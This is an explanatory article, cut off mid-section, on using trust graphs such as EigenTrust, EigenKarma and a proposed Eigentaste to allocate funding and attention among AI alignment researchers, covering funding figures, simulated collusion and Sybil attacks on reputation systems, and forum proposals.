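# Trust graphs for allocating attention and funding among AI alignment researchers

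## The allocation problem and the idea of a trust graph

A trust graph is a network of people connected by directed links. Each link is an endorsement, a recorded statement by one person that another is trustworthy or does good work. A calculation passes trust along the links, so people endorsed by trusted people become trusted too. Engineers have used the same idea to rank web pages and to find reliable partners in file-sharing networks. Since 2022, people working on AI alignment have proposed using trust graphs to help decide which alignment researchers to read and which to fund.

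Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and how to keep them under human control as they grow more capable. This is close to the definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that runs a grant programme in the field. Much of the research concerns systems that do not exist yet. A method that works on current models may fail on later ones, so nobody can yet test its value conclusively.

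Researchers also start from incompatible assumptions. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* classifies research agendas partly by their assumptions about how hard alignment is. People who improve models by correcting their outputs tend to assume that a model will struggle to deceive its trainers without practice. People who work on AI control work from the assumption that early powerful systems are already trying to subvert their safeguards, and ask how to get useful work out of them anyway. As a result, careful researchers in one camp can see careful work from the other as a distraction.

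Experts disagree even about whole subfields. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, praised researchers who had taken on ambitious problems without success. Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks, had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because its practitioners could have been doing something else. The answer an outsider gets about an interpretability proposal may therefore depend mostly on which expert they ask. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide, warns future grantmakers that their experts will sometimes disagree and that they will have to work out whose opinion to trust. A trust graph is an attempt to work this out openly, using a stated rule.

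### What is scarce

For most of the field's history, the obvious shortage was money. According to 80,000 Hours, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025, a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. In a May 2026 hiring notice, Coefficient itself gave a slightly lower figure of around $1 billion, which covers both AI safety and catastrophic biological risks.

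Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, provided Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since done so (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Chen suspects that the fortunes behind safety funding depend heavily on AI valuations, so a crash could take much of the money away.

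Two recent examples show how differently funders can allocate money. AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with an international coalition of backers, has £27 million. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them all, sent a shortlist of 101 to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. Coefficient committed a larger sum to one organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million for a new alignment nonprofit, plus $52 million conditional on its hiring and computing needs. It says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Berger called it Coefficient's biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Coefficient's technical safety team granted more than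 $150 million in all of 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

Nobody knows exactly how many people compete for these sums. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The author based these figures on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and intuition. One commenter pointed out that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suspected an undercount of 50 to 100 per cent. By the published estimate, the Alignment Project's first round received more applications than there are full-time technical researchers, so many applicants were probably unknown to everyone who assessed them.

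With budgets of this size, the supply of people to vet proposals also becomes a constraint. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient, wrote that a new grantmaker there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and that when the organisation hires one person fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Some readers disagreed. One, who has served as a temporary evaluator for another funder, named five established organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million and asked why finding them took rare expertise. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient cannot re-examine every grantee every few months, and that new staff would spend much of their time finding founders for projects that do not exist yet. Both may be right, since money for well-known groups looks fairly easy to place, while funding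 unknown people takes hours that funders lack. Endorsements from people who know the applicants might save some of those hours.

Readers' attention is also scarce. Arb Research gathered over 3,000 links for its 2025 review and listed about 800, up from roughly 300 the year before. It spent around two hours on each entry and still judged the result "too long to read". The compilers concede that they mostly catch work that is already easy to describe. They tend to miss early or awkward research, for which a recommendation from someone close to the work would help most.

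### A graph of three people

*Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) defines a trust graph as a set of entities joined by weighted, directed links, and illustrates it with three nodes. A grant decision can have the same structure. Ana, who allocates grants, has followed Boris's research for years and endorses him at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Boris has supervised Clara and endorses her at 0.8. Ana has never heard of Clara. The graph has one link from Ana to Boris and another from Boris to Clara. Because the links are directed, Clara gains nothing by announcing that she trusts Ana.

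A trust graph produces recommendations by treating trust as transitive. If Ana trusts Boris and Boris trusts Clara, then Ana trusts Clara to some degree, normally less than she trusts Boris. Among hundreds of people, there are so many paths that a computer has to combine them. EigenTrust, a 2003 system for file-sharing networks, does this with a method that most later proposals adapt.

Any such calculation needs a starting point. If it starts from Ana, it produces a personalised score, and a viewer who trusts other people would see different scores. A community can instead choose seeds, people it trusts from the outset, and compute one global score per person, which is the same for every viewer. A funder also needs a payout rule, a formula or procedure that turns scores into money or attention. Two funders with identical scores could adopt very different payout rules.

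Ana's endorsement of Boris is ambiguous, however. She may admire his papers, or she may think he is a good judge of other people's papers, and only the second gives her a reason to care about Clara. A passage quoted in Open Measure's *Trust Transitivity (Dictionary Entry)* uses a friend's advice about a plumber to separate trust in a person from trust in that person's recommendations. A commenter on *Scaling Networks of Trust* argued that the naivety that keeps some people honest also stops them from noticing when others lie. Doing good research and judging it well probably go together more often than being honest and noticing lies, since reading others' work critically is part of doing good research. But a supervisor who is loyal to every student, or a specialist who never reads outside a narrow topic, can do good research and still be a poor judge of other people's work.

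Trust also depends on the subject. *Trust is Neither Scalar Nor a Snapshot* gives the example of trusting a friend with a secret but not with financial advice. Boris may be a good judge of interpretability proposals but a poor judge of economics theorems, and one number per person cannot express the difference. A system could ask for separate endorsements of work and judgement on each topic, but busy people would then have to answer many more questions.

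### Where transitivity fails

Christianson (2013) observes in *Living in an Impossible World* that trust is easier to hand on if the model treats it as transitive, which gives designers a practical reason to assume that it is. People's ordinary behaviour suggests that trust is only partly transitive. *The transitivity of trust* gives the example of a secret. If a friend has a one per cent chance of failing you, and the friend's friend has the same, the chance that at least one fails is just under two per cent. Most people would feel much less safe than that, perhaps because they doubt their friends' judgement about whom to trust.

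Some of this caution is sensible even when everyone is honest. Boris has seen how Clara deals with failed experiments and wrong turns. Ana hears only his verdict, so she cannot tell whether he has misjudged Clara or has a lower standard than Ana does. A fourth person who hears the verdict from Ana knows even less.

Repeating someone else's endorsement does more damage, because it looks like corroboration. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 unknown applicants do excellent work, and that a competent reader endorses 60 per cent of the excellent ones and 10 per cent of the rest. That reader endorses 60 excellent applicants and 190 others, so one endorsement raises the chance that an applicant is excellent from 5 per cent to 24 per cent. If a second, equally competent reader judges those 250 independently, they endorse 36 excellent applicants and 19 others, and the chance rises to about 65 per cent. If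 the second reader merely repeats the first one's opinion, the chance stays at 24 per cent. The graph has two links in both cases, and neither link records how the endorser formed their view. Refusing all second-hand opinion would also be a mistake, because it would lose the increase from 5 to 24 per cent.

Transitivity can also commit people to choices they never made. *Why isn't trust transitive?*, a 1996 paper on cryptographic security, describes situations in which B can effectively add to A's trust assumptions. Ana may have thought hard about Boris, and then find her money going to somebody three steps away on the recommendation of people she has never considered. Letting trust weaken with each step reduces that risk but also limits how far trust can spread. *Trust transitivity in social networks* modelled random networks and found that trust can spread across a large network only if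 some links carry absolute trust, which few researchers would place in a colleague. In a grant system that behaved like the model, people far from the starting points would receive almost nothing, however good their work.

### Four failures

A Sybil attack gains influence through many fake identities. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe link farming, the version that web search engines faced, in which many new pages link to the attacker's page. If a funder only counted endorsements, Clara could open fifty accounts and endorse herself fifty times. Starting the calculation from seeds weakens this attack, because accounts that no trusted person endorses have no trust to pass on. The attacker then needs an attack edge, an endorsement from an honest person to an identity the attacker controls.

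Members of a collusion ring endorse one another to raise their scores, by explicit or tacit agreement, and they need no fake accounts to do it. Two collaborators who sincerely admire each other create the same pair of links as two who have made a deal, so no one can tell them apart from the graph alone.

Insularity is the tendency of trust to stay within the group where it started, regardless of the quality of work outside it. It can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship across AI safety and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as social bias. Over 80 per cent of collaborations fell within one field or the other, and removing a small number of bridging authors or papers left the two far more segregated. Co-authorship is only a rough stand-in for endorsement,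 and people tend to write with those who share their methods. Still, a trust graph with all its seeds in AI safety would have few paths into ethics. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts welcomed venues meant for both communities but felt that safety dominated them. One remarked that "the safety groups have money and presence".

Entrenchment is the tendency of people with standing to gain more because of it. A well-known researcher gets endorsements from her many readers, and those endorsements bring her more readers, while an equally able but unknown researcher gets neither. In the argument over Coefficient's hiring, Muehlhauser named four colleagues who had joined early in their careers as evidence that generalist posts were open to recent graduates. A reader replied that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are weak evidence about hiring, but if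 a trust graph's seeds were chosen from such a group, their acquaintances would have an advantage.

### What would count as fair

A working definition of fair allocation can consist of four tests:

1. Equally good work has a similar chance of money or attention, whatever its author's connections.
2. Newcomers can get in.
3. Nobody can buy or fake a score.
4. People can get an explanation of a decision that affects them, and can contest it.

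No system will pass all of these completely, and doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. A real newcomer and a fake identity look much alike in a trust graph because both are recent accounts with no history and one or two endorsements. A waiting period or a demand for more endorsements holds up both. If a funder publishes its rule and its list of endorsements, a rejected applicant can find the mistake in her case, but an attacker can also find the person whose endorsement would be easiest to obtain. Endorsers who know that their names will appear may also stop being candid, particularly about people they will meet again.

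The most direct way to meet the test of equal chances would be to have several competent people read every application closely without knowing who wrote it. But funders have too few such people, which is the reason for building a trust graph.

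## EigenTrust: ranking peers in file-sharing networks

EigenTrust is an algorithm that turns the ratings members of a network give one another into one global score per member. Its designers built it for peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users' computers, called peers, send files directly to each other and anyone can join under an invented name. In the early 2000s, malicious peers on such networks answered almost any search with decoys, which were broken or tampered-with files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed identifying the malicious peers instead of the decoys, since one peer can produce any number of decoys. The International World Wide Web Conference Committee gave the paper a Test of Time award in 2019.

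### From ratings to scores

Each peer first rates its own downloads. After every download, peer i gives the sender, peer j, +1 if the download was satisfactory and −1 if it was not. The local rating s(i, j) is the sum of these scores.

Next, the algorithm normalises these ratings, which means scaling them so that each peer's ratings of others add up to one:

c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i, k), 0)

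EigenTrust counts negative ratings as zero, then divides each peer's ratings by their sum. If a peer's local ratings of three others are 6, 2 and −5, it gives them 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Every peer therefore has exactly one unit of trust to give. Without this limit, two accomplices could rate each other at a million and outweigh everyone else.

Peer i can ask the peers it trusts for their ratings of peer k and weight each rating by its trust in the peer that gave it. The weighted sum is Σⱼ c(i, j) c(j, k). Peer i can then ask the peers that those peers trust, and so on. If C is the table of all normalised ratings, each further round of asking means multiplying by Cᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped. In a well-connected network, every peer that keeps asking ends up with the same list of scores. This list is the principal eigenvector of Cᵀ, which gives the algorithm its name.

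The full version adds seeds, or "pre-trusted peers" in the paper's terms:

t(k+1) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p

Here t(k) is the list of everyone's scores after round k. The calculation starts from the list p, which divides one unit of trust equally among the seeds and gives everyone else zero. In each round, a share 1 − a of all trust moves along the endorsements, and the remaining share a, the restart probability, goes back to the seeds. A peer that has rated nobody positively passes its trust to the seeds.

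In an example with four people, A is the only seed and the parameter a is 0.2. A endorses B and C equally, B endorses C, and C endorses A. D is a newcomer whom nobody has endorsed.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.080 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.208 | 0.272 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.418 | 0.208 | 0.374 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0 |
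| Final | 0.472 | 0.189 | 0.340 | 0 |

In round 1, A passes 0.4 each to B and C and gets 0.2 back as the seed. The scores fluctuate for a few rounds and then settle. A endorsed B and C equally, but C finishes well above B because B also endorses C. D stays at zero, so its endorsements have no weight.

If C alone endorses D, dividing its trust equally between A and D, D's score rises to 0.120. C's own score falls from 0.340 to 0.299 because some of the trust that used to return to C through A now passes through D first. If a system paid people according to their scores, C would have a small financial reason not to endorse the newcomer.

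The scores also take little computation. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores stopped changing noticeably after fewer than ten rounds. Much of their paper deals with how to run the calculation without a central computer, a problem that a funder would not have. Since peers could lie about their own scores, several other peers compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote.

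### The random walk and PageRank

A long random walk through the network gives a more intuitive way to understand the scores. At each step, the walker usually moves to someone the current person endorses, chosen in proportion to how much the current person trusts them. With probability a, she jumps back to a seed instead. A person's score is the share of her time that she spends with them. In the example, she spends 47 per cent of her time with A and never meets D.

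PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, uses the same mathematics. *PageRank beyond the Web* (2014) describes a surfer who tosses a coin on each page to decide whether to follow a link or jump elsewhere. In standard PageRank, the surfer is equally likely to follow any link on a page and can jump to any page on the web. EigenTrust weights the links by past ratings and allows jumps only to seeds. *Black Hole Metric* (Buzzanca, Carchiolo et al., 2018) gives 0.85 as the usual probability of following a link, so the usual restart probability is 0.15.

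The restart probability determines how far trust spreads from the seeds. With a at 0.2, the walker follows four links on average between restarts, and 41 per cent of walks last at least four links. If the walker always restarts from one person, how often it visits each peer gives that person's personalised scores. Kamvar and colleagues suggested a simpler compromise, in which each peer mixes the global scores with its own direct ratings. A peer can then avoid another that has treated it badly but treats everyone else well.

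Restarts can also help when people are trustworthy on some subjects but not others. *TrustFlow* (2026), which adapts PageRank to networks of AI agents, describes a 2002 variant of PageRank that computes a separate ranking for each topic by restarting only at pages known to belong to that topic. A funder could run the calculation once with seeds from interpretability and once with seeds from AI control. But both runs would use the same links, so if an interpretability researcher had endorsed a friend's work in economics, the friend would still gain trust in the interpretability ranking.

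### What normalisation loses

Giving every peer one unit of trust to distribute prevents inflated ratings but discards information. Kamvar and colleagues concede that a peer's normalised rating is zero for both strangers and peers that have sent it bad files. The ratings are also relative, so two peers rated equally by the same peer may both be excellent or both be mediocre.

*Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) shows how much information normalisation can discard. In its example, a buyer, Alice, has traded 1,000 times with each of three sellers. In one version, Charlie has 9 positive ratings and Bob has 1, and the rest of their ratings are neutral. In the other, Charlie has 900 positive ratings and Bob has 100. Normalisation gives Charlie 0.9 and Bob 0.1 in both versions, so Charlie scores the same with 9 positive ratings as with 900. David, the third seller, gets zero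 whether he has 900 negative ratings or equal numbers of good and bad ones.

Even the local rating loses a lot of information, because it is the number of satisfactory transactions minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. *EigenTrust++* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compares a peer that has 10,000 satisfactory and 9,980 unsatisfactory transactions with one that has 20 satisfactory transactions and no unsatisfactory ones, and both get a local rating of 20.

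In a trust graph of researchers, this would matter most for people who know few researchers worth endorsing. A reviewer who knows only two people in the field, and rates both poorly, still gives each of them half a unit of trust. Buzzanca and colleagues propose adding an artificial node, the black hole, which receives the trust an endorser withholds and redistributes it at random across the network. If the reviewer rated each acquaintance 1 out of 10, each would receive 0.05 and the black hole 0.9. A community with seeds could send the withheld trust to the seeds instead.

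Recording bad opinions is harder. A reviewer who found Clara's proposals careless can only decline to endorse her, and the graph would look the same if the reviewer had never heard of her. A funder would want to know which it was. However, Simone and colleagues point out that systems with only positive ratings are robust against slander. That protection probably has some value in a small field where people compete for the same grants.

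### Simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated networks. In the main experiments, they combined 63 good peers, three of them seeds, with enough malicious peers to make up as much as 70 per cent of the network. To favour the attackers, they had malicious peers connect to the ten best-connected peers on joining and answer searches for a wider range of popular files than the seeds did. Good peers mistakenly sent a bad file 5 per cent of the time. Each peer searched for files, chose a source among those that answered, and tried again if the file was bad. The program recalculated all scores after every 50 rounds of searching.

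In one experiment, the malicious peers formed a closed chain in which each gave all its trust to the next. With 40 per cent of peers malicious, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake when peers chose their sources at random, compared with about 10 per cent under EigenTrust. EigenTrust kept the share of fakes about as low when the attackers did not form a chain. Downloaders judged 5 per cent of files bad even in a network without attackers, so EigenTrust prevented most of the damage the attackers would otherwise have done.

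The attackers did better when they sometimes sent real files, a strategy the designers called camouflage. In a test with 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, it worked best when the attackers sent real files half the time, and 28 per cent of all downloads were then fake. But to earn trust, the attackers had to store and distribute the real files they wanted to keep off the network.

Using spies made the attack more efficient. These malicious peers sent only good files, so their ratings never fell, and they gave all the trust they earned from downloaders to accomplices who sent only fakes. By supplying about 500 real files, the attackers caused about 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of real files under camouflage. EigenTrust still did better than choosing peers at random in every mixture of spies and accomplices that its designers tried.

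Spies exploit Kamvar and colleagues' assumption that peers who are honest about files are also likely to be honest in their ratings. Ana's endorsement of Boris is ambiguous in the same way, because his papers may be excellent even if his recommendations are not. A researcher with a strong record who endorses weak friends has the same effect on the graph as a spy, even if he means no harm.

*Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues, 2023) later found the same weakness in a simulated online market of 100 people. Everyone traded honestly for the first half of the run, and then a tenth of them began to cheat. EigenTrust caught those who cheated consistently, whether alone or in groups. When the cheats used camouflage or spies, their scores jumped and stayed high. When they also gave honest ratings some of the time, their scores rose and fell repeatedly,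 and Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a platform could treat such swings as a warning sign. This would be hard to use among researchers, who might produce only a few papers a year, too few for a pattern to appear.

The designers also admit that EigenTrust has no defence against a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads and otherwise behaves well. Averaging past behaviour gives little protection against failures that are rare but very harmful.

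### Why the seeds are essential

Kamvar and colleagues call the seeds essential because restarting at them guarantees that the calculation settles on a single answer and breaks up groups of colluding peers. Without restarts, a walker who entered a closed ring of colluders would never leave it.

The four-person example shows how much restarts help and where they fall short. Suppose C stops endorsing A and instead endorses an accomplice, E, who endorses C back. Without restarts, C and E end up with all the trust in the network. With a at 0.2, they hold 0.72 of it, C with 0.40 and E with 0.32. Raising a to 0.5 would cut their joint share to 0.375, but A alone would then hold half of all trust. The pair does so well because A and B both still endorse C. A ring that nobody outside endorsed would score zero, regardless of its size.

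E could be a second account that C controls. Traupman tested this attack in a simulated marketplace in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (2007). The attacker and his fake accounts endorse each other, so a walker who reaches him keeps coming back until she restarts. One fake account measurably raised the attacker's score, and 50 fake accounts more than doubled it. Traupman concludes that the original claims of robustness against collusion are false. The colluders in the original closed-chain experiment sent only fake files, so honest peers had no reason to rate them above zero and they had little trust to build on. Fake accounts multiply the trust that an attacker already has, so the attack would suit a moderately respected researcher better than an outsider.

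Seeds have even more to gain from creating fake accounts. In the same tests, fake accounts that a seed created scored nine times as high, on average, as those that other users created. Traupman calls the power of seeds "an invitation for corruption". Kamvar and colleagues recognised the danger and advised choosing very few seeds, such as the network's own designers, but left the method of choosing to future research. They also noted that seeds could remain anonymous, because seeds' scores in their simulations were above average but rarely the highest. Anonymity would protect an alignment funder's seeds from lobbying, but it would also prevent rejected applicants from questioning the seeds' judgement.

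An honest seed can accidentally raise a cheater's score. Lian, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (2007), ran EigenTrust on a month of real records from a Chinese file-sharing network with more than 161,000 users. They chose ten well-known users as seeds and set a to 0.1. One seed, whom they call Ted, had downloaded 734 kilobytes from Larry, who was working with partners to inflate his standing. That was only 0.59 per cent of Ted's downloads, but it raised Larry's score nearly tenfold and his rank from 1,905th to 334th.

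This small transfer from a seed had a large effect because the formula guarantees each seed a large share of the network's trust. With ten seeds and a set to 0.1, each seed receives at least 1 per cent of the total. Larry's 0.59 per cent of Ted's minimum share, after the deduction for restarts, comes to about 0.00005, which is more than eight times the average user's entire score of about 0.000006.

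The Maze records also show that EigenTrust can give generous users low scores when their group is insular. A user called Wayne had sent files to 722 accounts on 614 different machines and showed no signs of collusion, yet he was in a group with scores roughly a thousand times lower than those of others with similar uploads. Most of the people he helped belonged to his own university, which had downloaded 5.6 terabytes from the rest of the network and sent back only 172 gigabytes, about 3 per cent as much. Little trust came in from outside, so everyone at the university scored badly, however much they shared. By contrast, several of the 14 colluders whom the researchers had identified by other means scored well.

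Maze was a harsh test in that Lian and colleagues had no ratings to work with. They treated download volume as trust, so a colluder's repeated transfers to his own accounts counted as endorsements. But Wayne's low score did not depend on anyone cheating. A research group that reads the mainstream literature closely but has few mainstream readers would be in his position.

### Always picking the best

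EigenTrust uses its scores to choose which peer supplies a file when several offer it. The most obvious rule is to pick the peer with the highest score. Kamvar and colleagues suspected that this would create a vicious circle, since a peer that supplies more files collects more good ratings and so supplies still more files.

They tested this on a network of 20 good peers, with no attackers and no seeds. After 20 rounds of searching, they measured each peer's share of all uploads under three rules. The first rule always chose the highest-scoring peer among those that answered. The second chose among them at random, ignoring scores. The third chose with probability proportional to score, but reserved 10 per cent of choices for peers with a score of zero. They added this reserve because newcomers start at zero and might otherwise never get a chance to earn a score.

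When peers always downloaded from the top scorer, one peer was on its way to supplying nearly every download of the files it had. A different peer became dominant each time the designers repeated the experiment. All 20 peers were honest, so the dominant peer owed its position largely to early luck. Under the proportional rule, the busiest peer supplied 8 per cent of all downloads, compared with 5 per cent under an even split, and the overall distribution was close to that of random choice.

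Choosing peers with probability proportional to their trust scores spread the traffic and, in EigenTrust's tests, kept out fake files as well as always choosing the top scorer did. All the other experiments used this proportional method.

This is the most useful of the EigenTrust results for anyone who distributes grants. Entrenchment in the experiment came mostly from the rule for choosing which peer to download from, and changing that rule could remove most of it without changing how trust was calculated. A funder who gives everything to the top-ranked applicants is using the rule that performed worst. But the parallel is limited, because dividing a budget among 20 researchers may leave each with too little to do the work, whereas splitting downloads among 20 honest peers wastes nothing, since a good copy of a file is equally useful from any of them.

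Traupman found that EigenTrust scores grew roughly in line with the number of transactions, so even proportional choice favours experienced traders over equally honest but less active ones. Among researchers, the equivalent would be a preference for people who have been in the field long enough to have met many potential endorsers.

### Capturing the newcomers' reserve

The reserve for unknown peers allows a Sybil attack, in which an attacker adds thousands of new peers to the network. Whenever somebody picks one, it sends a fake file, disconnects, and returns under a new name. Bad ratings have no effect because the attacker abandons each identity after one use.

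If 20 real newcomers share the reserve equally, each can expect to supply 0.5 per cent of all downloads. If an attacker adds 1,980 fake peers, each real newcomer's share falls to 0.005 per cent, and the attacker supplies 9.9 per cent of all downloads without having earned any trust. The damage cannot exceed the reserve, but the newcomers lose nearly all the help it was supposed to give them. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that good peers could then almost never build a reputation.

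The attack also undermines one of the designers' own principles, that newcomers should have no advantage, so that a peer with a bad record would gain nothing by changing its name. Giving newcomers a score of zero achieves this only if peers with that score get no benefit, and the reserve gives them one.

The EigenTrust paper proposed making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring each new user to read distorted text from an image. Software can now read such text too. A funder could require more, such as proof of identity or an interview, but protecting the reserve this way would take staff time for each applicant. Later researchers proved that some exposure to fake identities is unavoidable when everyone sees the same scores, so a funder can limit such attacks but cannot eliminate them by changing how those scores are calculated.

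### Fake files and weak research

EigenTrust's good results depend on people being able to check files. Someone who downloads a song and hears noise knows at once that the file is bad and rates the sender accordingly, so errors build up slowly in the scores and are soon corrected. But someone who reads a weak paper may miss the weakness, as may the next ten readers, and in alignment it may take years for anyone to notice.

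Fan and colleagues tested EigenTrust with less reliable ratings. They rebuilt the original simulation and got almost the same results when good peers rated honestly. They then made the good peers give false ratings some of the time, and fake downloads rose steadily with the proportion of false ratings. When 40 per cent of ratings were false and between 10 and 30 per cent of peers were malicious, peers who used EigenTrust received more fake files than peers who chose at random.

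The false ratings in this experiment represented jealousy or malice, but a sincere reviewer who misjudges a paper adds the same wrong rating to the graph. Nobody knows how often alignment researchers misjudge one another's work, and a rate of 40 per cent may be too pessimistic. They are also likely to make similar mistakes, because people who trained together tend to overlook the same flaws. More endorsements from the same circle would not correct those mistakes.

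## EigenKarma and later proposals for alignment researchers

The first detailed proposal to apply this method to alignment researchers dates from 2022. Its author expected funding to grow faster than the number of grantmakers, who would have less time to check whether applicants did useful work or mainly wanted the money. The author worried that weak research would distract the field, and that withdrawing a grant while plenty of money still went to others would cause bitter disputes. The author wanted a network based on EigenTrust in which all researchers could help vet one another.

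A grantmaker could pick any group as seeds and see how an applicant scored from that group's point of view. She might start from interpretability researchers and find that an applicant scored highly, or that someone had worked for two years without convincing anyone she trusted. Researchers could import their past upvotes from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, discussion sites where alignment researchers often post, and adjust the result by hand.

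The author also wanted tools to flag suspicious voting, such as two people giving points only to each other. A flag would give staff a reason to investigate, but the tools would also flag two honest collaborators on an obscure topic.

Each person might have two scores, one for promise and one for results. A funder could then pay a capable student to learn without pretending she had already produced something valuable. A later addition put support services, such as training programmes, in a separate category. Researchers could send trust to a service they found useful, but the service could not send trust to researchers, so running a popular programme would not give anyone a say in who counted as a good researcher.

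LessWrong's developers had already considered a simpler version with one global score per user. Habryka, who helped rebuild the site in 2017, experimented with giving more weight to the votes of users whom trusted users had upvoted. By 2019 he had found several drawbacks, according to *Improving on the Karma System*, a 2021 post that quotes him. He did not know how much voting power to give new users. A change anywhere in the network would also affect everyone's score, so a writer's score could move when nobody had voted on their work. This would give writers a weaker signal about what readers liked.

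One of his colleagues doubted that the extra complexity was worth it. He guessed that the scores would have a correlation of at least 0.95 with the results of a much simpler weighted vote, though nobody had checked. Even with a correlation that high, the two methods could place many of the people near a funding cut-off on opposite sides of it.

### The EigenKarma prototype

Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds tools for the field, turned the idea into software. *EigenKarma* (Karlsson, February 2023) describes their prototype. Users upvote posts as they would on any forum. Each upvote also records a little trust in the post's author, and that trust spreads to the people the author has upvoted.

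EigenKarma gives each viewer personalised scores and has no global score. If an author collected a million upvotes from fake accounts, a viewer who trusted none of those accounts would see no change in the author's score. One person who had studied the documentation thought the calculation was basically PageRank with votes in place of links. On that reading, if Ana has upvoted Boris eight times and Clara twice, Boris gets 0.8 of her trust and Clara gets 0.2.

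The prototype ran on a website and as a Discord bot. The volunteers were testing it at Superlinear Prizes, Apart Research and a few other communities. At least one Discord server used a related version that started from the moderators' view for every user, which produces a global score.

Karlsson suggested several uses, including filtering a forum's front page and counting only citations of a researcher's work by authors the reader trusted. For grantmakers, he repeated the pitch's idea of choosing a seed group and looking for applicants who scored highly. He said this would not replace due diligence but could reduce the time needed to assess a proposal's technical details or an applicant's reputation.

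EigenKarma's lead developer wanted $75,000 to return to the project full-time for a year. An EA Forum developer replied that the forum already used an approximate global version of EigenKarma, and a LessWrong reader opened a prediction market on whether either site would adopt it by 2025. Someone who had hoped to improve the software later called it "basically abandoned". No grantmaker appears to have used it to make a decision.

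### What an upvote measures

Several readers objected that EigenKarma treated an upvote for a piece of writing as trust in its author's judgement. One said he would now hesitate to upvote a good point made by someone with terrible judgement. Another did not want his upvotes for articles on mathematics to become indirect support for Buddhism. Most people who vote on forums post little or nothing, and under EigenKarma a good judge who never posts would earn no trust.

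Karlsson answered that, in his experience, people who share poor material also tend to produce it, but he agreed that the strength of the link was an open question. The developers were experimenting with several kinds of upvote, so that voters could show whether a post had raised their opinion of someone's programming or research. One reader suggested that people who upvote the same posts should automatically gain some trust in one another, which would give a score to people who vote but don't post. Another pointed out that a bot could then earn trust by upvoting everything.

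Counting upvotes also favours people who post a lot. In one reader's example, a user upvotes 20 of a prolific author's 200 posts and all 5 posts by an author she admires. EigenKarma would give the prolific author four times as much trust. Using the share of posts upvoted would fix that case, but 5 out of 5 would then count for as much as 50 out of 50, which is a much better record.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard statistical correction, handles both cases by adding one to the number of upvotes and two to the number of posts. The three authors would score about 0.10 for 20 upvotes on 200 posts, 0.86 for 5 on 5 and 0.98 for 50 on 50. But the software would also need a record of which posts the voter had read, since she may never have opened most of the 180 she didn't upvote.

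### A donor's plan for a fellowship

The idea was proposed again on 23 December 2025, when a pseudonymous donor posted *Alignment Fellowship* (rich_anon, 2025) on LessWrong. The donor was considering paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they liked. The money was for people who wanted to reduce existential risk but spent much of their time on other work for income. The donor thought that repeated grant applications harmed such people's research by making them worry constantly about how others would judge it.

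Every member of the Alignment Forum would have one vote and could delegate it to someone else. Anyone could nominate anyone in the world, including themselves, and the three people with the most votes would get the money. The donor hoped that a crowd would find talent at least as well as grantmakers do, while taking less time overall.

A delegated vote passes trust along a chain, as in EigenTrust, but each member can delegate to only one person. Because every member's vote counts equally, the membership list is the main defence against fake accounts. The donor asked whether to restrict voting to people who had registered before a certain date. That would exclude accounts created to win the grant, but also every real newcomer.

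The post mentioned the Thiel Fellowship's $200,000 as a possible amount, at which three awards would cost $600,000. One commenter thought that $75,000 a year would bring most of the benefit, and at that rate the same money would support four people for two years. The commenter also saw value in a minimal safety net of $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years, which the same money could provide to at least eight people. A fixed number of large awards makes small differences near the cut-off very important, because if the third and fourth candidates were almost level, one would get $200,000 and the other nothing.

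### Eigentaste's two questions

The LessWrong user "the gears to ascension" proposed replacing the vote with a trust graph, provisionally named Eigentaste. Participants would answer two questions about each person they rated.

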